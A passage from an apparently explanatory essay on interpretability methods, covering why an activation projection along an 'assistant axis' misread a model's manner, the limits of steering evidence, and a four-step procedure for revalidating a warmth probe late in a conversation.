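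The projection rose steadily towards the usual assistant range, but the judge's scores for assistant-like manner did not recover and, if anything, fell slightly, by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The model was still talking about its tastes, so someone relying on the projection alone would have wrongly concluded that it was back to normal.

The correlation between the projection and the judged manner was −0.80, but this is weaker evidence of an inverse relationship than it seems. If the correlation was calculated over the four doses, a rank correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time. Ding and colleagues also steered at only one layer and did not check whether stronger doses made the answers less fluent.

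The result doesn't contradict the experiments in which steering along the axis changed behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin edited 16 layers of the same model and asked about its identity, its experience, AI morality and safety, while the coding study asked about topics such as favourite programming languages. The change that stops a model from calling itself a ghost may differ from the change needed to alter its preference for Python.

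A reading can still be useful when steering along the same direction fails, just as a thermometer measures a fever without controlling the infection that causes it. But the researcher then has one less reason to trust the direction, and needs to show by other means that its score predicts the behaviour she cares about.

### Checking a warmth reading at turn 30

For the letter conversation, the researcher can revalidate the warmth direction on forks:

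1. At turns 3 and 30, she has the model answer the woman's next message several times with an instruction to be as warm as possible, and several times with an instruction to be as cool as possible. Judges who can't see the instructions confirm that the replies differ in warmth. She deletes the instructions, runs the replies through the model again and records their average scores. These are the cool and warm poles at each depth, and they show whether the scale has moved, shrunk or reversed.
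2. She adds the same prepared exchange about something neutral, such as converting cups to grams, to both forks and reads the reply. Since the words are identical, a drop in its score as large as the drop in the letter replies would suggest that the whole scale has moved.
3. She takes the readings only from the chatbot's turns, leaves out the drafted letters, and uses the same kind of token at both depths.
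4. She collects blind ratings of the warmth of replies at turn 31 in many conversations, and tests whether the readings predict these ratings better than a model given only the transcript does.

The instructed replies must be about the letter. In the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong while still getting 95% of basic facts right, so a direction tested only on neutral items could have passed even if it had reversed on the subject under discussion.

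They also can't calibrate a reading at the token that opens a reply. Once the researcher deletes the instruction, the warm and cool versions have the same text before that token, and therefore the same score. If she leaves the instruction in, the probe may just respond to the word "warm". She can therefore check an opening-token reading only by comparing it with the replies that follow. Each conversation provides a single reading at turn 31, however many replies she samples from it, so she needs many long conversations before she can say how well the readings predict warmth at that depth.
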